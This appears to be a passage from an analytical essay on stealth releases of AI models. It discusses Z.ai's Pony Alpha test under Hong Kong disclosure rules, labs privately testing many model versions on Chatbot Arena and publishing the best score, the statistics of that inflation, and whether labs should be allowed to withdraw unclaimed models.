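The gain went to Z.ai's shareholders, not to the company. A high share price helps the company when it sells new shares, as it would in Shanghai. To raise HK$10 billion, it would have to issue about 48 million shares at HK$208 but only about 25 million at HK$402. Z.ai therefore had a financial reason to welcome the attention, but that isn't evidence that it ran the test to raise its share price.

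A fund manager warned in the *Securities Times* that newly listed shares often fall back after such a rise. Z.ai's shares were much higher by June, when they closed at HK$2,410, as Chang and Feng reported in the *South China Morning Post*.

### What a listed company has to disclose

Hong Kong requires listed companies to publish "inside information" as soon as reasonably practicable. The market regulator's *Guidelines on Disclosure of Inside Information* (Securities and Futures Commission, 2012) define this as information that is specific, not generally known to the people likely to trade the shares, and likely to affect the price materially if they learn it.

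The fact that Pony Alpha was GLM-5 was certainly specific information. It was probably not "generally known", even though davedean had published strong evidence on 8 February. The commission does not normally count rumours or press speculation, even accurate ones, as general knowledge, because investors can't rely on them as they can on a company's statement.

It is harder to say whether the information was likely to affect the price. The commission lists innovative products as possible inside information but says each case depends on its circumstances. Companies have to judge the likely effect in advance, and a later jump in the price doesn't settle the question. Z.ai could argue that investors already expected GLM-5 in mid-February and that a test of it was routine. But journalists attributed a very large rise in the price to this information.

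A company may keep inside information secret in some cases, such as when it is a trade secret or concerns an unfinished deal. The company must take reasonable precautions, and the information must stay secret. The commission's example is a drug company that waits until it has registered a patent to announce a new medicine. GLM-5's unpublished design would fit this exception fairly easily. Z.ai's identity as the developer of a model anyone could already use fits less well, although the company might say that revealing it would have alerted competitors to the launch.

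The exception normally ends when the information is no longer confidential. On 10 February Taibo reported that informed sources had identified Pony Alpha as GLM-5 and spoken of "confidential projects" at Z.ai. The commission regards a largely accurate report of inside information as a sign that confidentiality has probably been lost. If it has, the company must make an announcement. The commission expects companies to use the stock exchange's electronic system and says a press release alone is unlikely to be enough.

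If the model's identity was inside information, Z.ai would have had to act quickly after the leak. Taibo's report appeared at 19:33, after the exchange had closed, and Z.ai launched GLM-5 the following evening, so any delay may have covered only one trading day.

Under *Chapter 13* of its listing rules, which covers continuing duties, HKEX can ask a company about unusual price movements and halt trading if the company can't answer promptly. Companies usually reply with a short announcement that their directors know of no reason for the movement. A company running a stealth test would find it hard to say that if its shares were rising on a true rumour about the test.

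Such tests also increase the number of people who know a secret. Besides Z.ai's staff, some people at OpenRouter had to know, and Kilo wrote that it could not reveal the lab's name, which suggests it also knew. The rules allow a company to tell partners who need the information and have a duty to keep it confidential. Anyone who used the information to buy shares before it became public could be guilty of insider dealing if it was price-sensitive.

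There is no evidence that anyone did this or that Z.ai broke any disclosure rule. Neither the exchange nor the commission is known to have made enquiries or taken action over Pony Alpha. Z.ai didn't respond when the *Securities Times* asked about the rumours, but this isn't suspicious, because companies generally have no duty to answer rumours and the commission prefers a formal announcement to a remark to one newspaper.

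### The 27 models in Chatbot Arena

A lab can claim an anonymous model if people praise it and say nothing if they dislike it. This is called selective disclosure, and the best-documented example comes from LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena.

In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues analysed data from about two million of the arena's contests between models and found that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the score of the one they preferred. In the run-up to its Llama 4 release, Meta had 27 private versions in the main arena and another 16 in the image arena. Google had 10 in the main arena, and the researchers found none from academic labs.

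The researchers also tested how much scores can vary by chance. The AI company Cohere, where several of them worked, entered two identical copies of one of its models. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. By hiding the lower score, a company could gain 17 points without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

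LMArena disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its rules on testing unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that any company could enter as many versions as LMArena had capacity for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025. LMArena also argued that choosing among versions helps companies find their best model, and that any advantage gained by luck disappears as new visitors vote. It calculated this advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

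LMArena replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped. That is true, but it doesn't answer the complaint, because a company that picks the highest of several scores benefits from this random variation. Willison was similarly disappointed by an earlier LMArena statement, which he thought had avoided the question of cherry-picking.

LMArena did promise a change. If a company tests more than 10 versions at once, LMArena will mark the released model's score as provisional until 2,000 new votes have come in.

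### Why the best of 27 scores is too high

Suppose a company enters 27 equally good versions of a model. Each gets a score that differs from the true value by a random error, and the errors are independent and follow the normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Some versions will be lucky and others unlucky. If the company publishes only the highest score, it will almost always publish a lucky one:

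expected best score = true score + c × standard error

Here c is the average value of the highest of N random draws from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For z to be the highest draw, one of the N draws has to land on z and the other N − 1 have to fall below it. Averaging over all possible values gives

c = N ∫ z φ(z) Φ(z)^(N−1) dz

where φ(z) is the height of the bell curve at z and Φ(z) is the chance that a draw falls below z.

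| Versions tested (N) | c |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

If a company tests 27 versions, the best score should be about two standard errors too high. Increasing the number of versions from one to ten raises the best score more than increasing it from ten to 50, so a company can get most of the advantage with fairly few versions.

The effect in points depends on the number of votes. For a model that wins about half of 3,000 votes against opponents of known strength, the standard error is about 6.3 points. The highest of 27 such scores would then be about 13 points too high, and the highest of 50 about 14, which is close to LMArena's figure of 11. A 13-point lead over another model corresponds to an expected win rate of only about 52%, but it can move a model up a few places in the ranking when several have nearly the same score.

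New votes reduce the error. If the model gets another 3,000 votes after its release and LMArena combines them with the old ones, the advantage falls from 13 points to about 6.5. After 27,000 new votes, it falls to about 1.3. However, most press coverage of a new model comes in its first days, when the score is least reliable.

Singh and colleagues got a larger effect in a simulation, where testing 20 versions raised the best score by about 50 points. With 20 versions c is 1.87, so the scores must have had a standard deviation of about 27 points. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. The spread is more plausible if the versions differ in quality, but then part of the gain is real. If true quality varies as much as the random errors do, luck accounts for half of the winner's expected lead.

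Outsiders don't know the scores of Meta's 27 versions or how much they differed, so the calculation can't show how many points Meta gained. It shows only that a company can gain points even if all its versions are equally good.

### Does this apply to Pony Alpha?

The arena calculation hardly applies to Pony Alpha. Z.ai is known to have listed only one version of GLM-5 on OpenRouter, and with a single version c is zero. Developers also didn't give it a score that Z.ai could publish or hide. OpenAI came slightly closer to the arena case when it tested two versions of GPT-4.1 as Quasar Alpha and Optimus Alpha, but picking the better score of two equal models would raise the score by only about half a standard error on average.

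Z.ai would also have struggled to disown Pony Alpha. It had promised GLM-5 for around the Spring Festival and planned to publish the weights, along with the tokenizer. Anyone who had saved Pony Alpha's token counts could then have compared them with GLM-5's. To prevent that comparison, Z.ai would have had to postpone or abandon its new flagship. Even that might not have hidden the connection, because davedean had linked the model to Z.ai within two days.

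A lab whose weights and tokenizer are private can withdraw more easily. So can one testing an experiment that it doesn't need to launch.

Z.ai could still choose which facts about the test to publish. It reported the flattering fact of how many people had guessed Claude or DeepSeek, but not how often the model failed or how many users came back. This is a milder and very common form of selective disclosure.

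The practice may also distort the record of stealth releases. If labs test ten models anonymously and claim only the six that do well, the public will know of six successes and none of the four failures. People may then conclude that an unnamed model on OpenRouter is probably a famous lab's next success, and try the next one with that expectation.

### Models that nobody has claimed

The best-known examples don't help much in estimating how often this happens, because writers naturally choose cases whose outcome is known. The Hugging Face article, for instance, mentions Quasar Alpha and Sherlock Alpha, whose makers both came forward.

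Some models had no confirmed maker in the reports about them. They include Omen Alpha and Union Alpha, both from September 2026, and Crouton Alpha, which OpenRouter listed in November. All three are recent, and their makers may still be testing them, so the lack of a confirmed maker isn't evidence that a lab has hidden a failure.

There seems to be no complete list of stealth releases that shows which ones their makers later claimed. OpenRouter could easily produce one, because it knows who supplied each model. An outsider could make a rough version by finding old stealth listings that lack the notice OpenRouter adds after a reveal. Models still unclaimed after a year would be worth investigating, although a lab can abandon a model for reasons other than poor quality, such as its cost or a change of plans.

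### The case for letting labs withdraw

An unfinished model is likely to have faults, and labs benefit from finding them before they launch it under their own name. Kilo openly invited Pony Alpha's users to look for the model's limits. If a test shows that a model damages files when editing them, the lab can fix the problem or drop the model. A listed company has another reason to be cautious, because releasing a bad early version under its own name could lower its share price even if the finished product would have been good.

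Labs that had to claim every test might run fewer public tests. Users would then discover more faults after launch, when they were paying for the model and relying on it. Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons to test unreleased models privately, but they object to unlimited tests with hidden results. They recommend that the arena set a public limit, such as three versions at a time, and permanently publish every score.

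This solution would be harder to apply to a gateway, which has no scores to publish. OpenRouter could instead name the maker of every stealth model after a fixed delay, such as six months. Labs would still have time to correct or abandon a model without immediate embarrassment, and developers would eventually learn who had received their prompts. Some labs would probably refuse to take part, especially if they were testing experimental models they never intended to sell.
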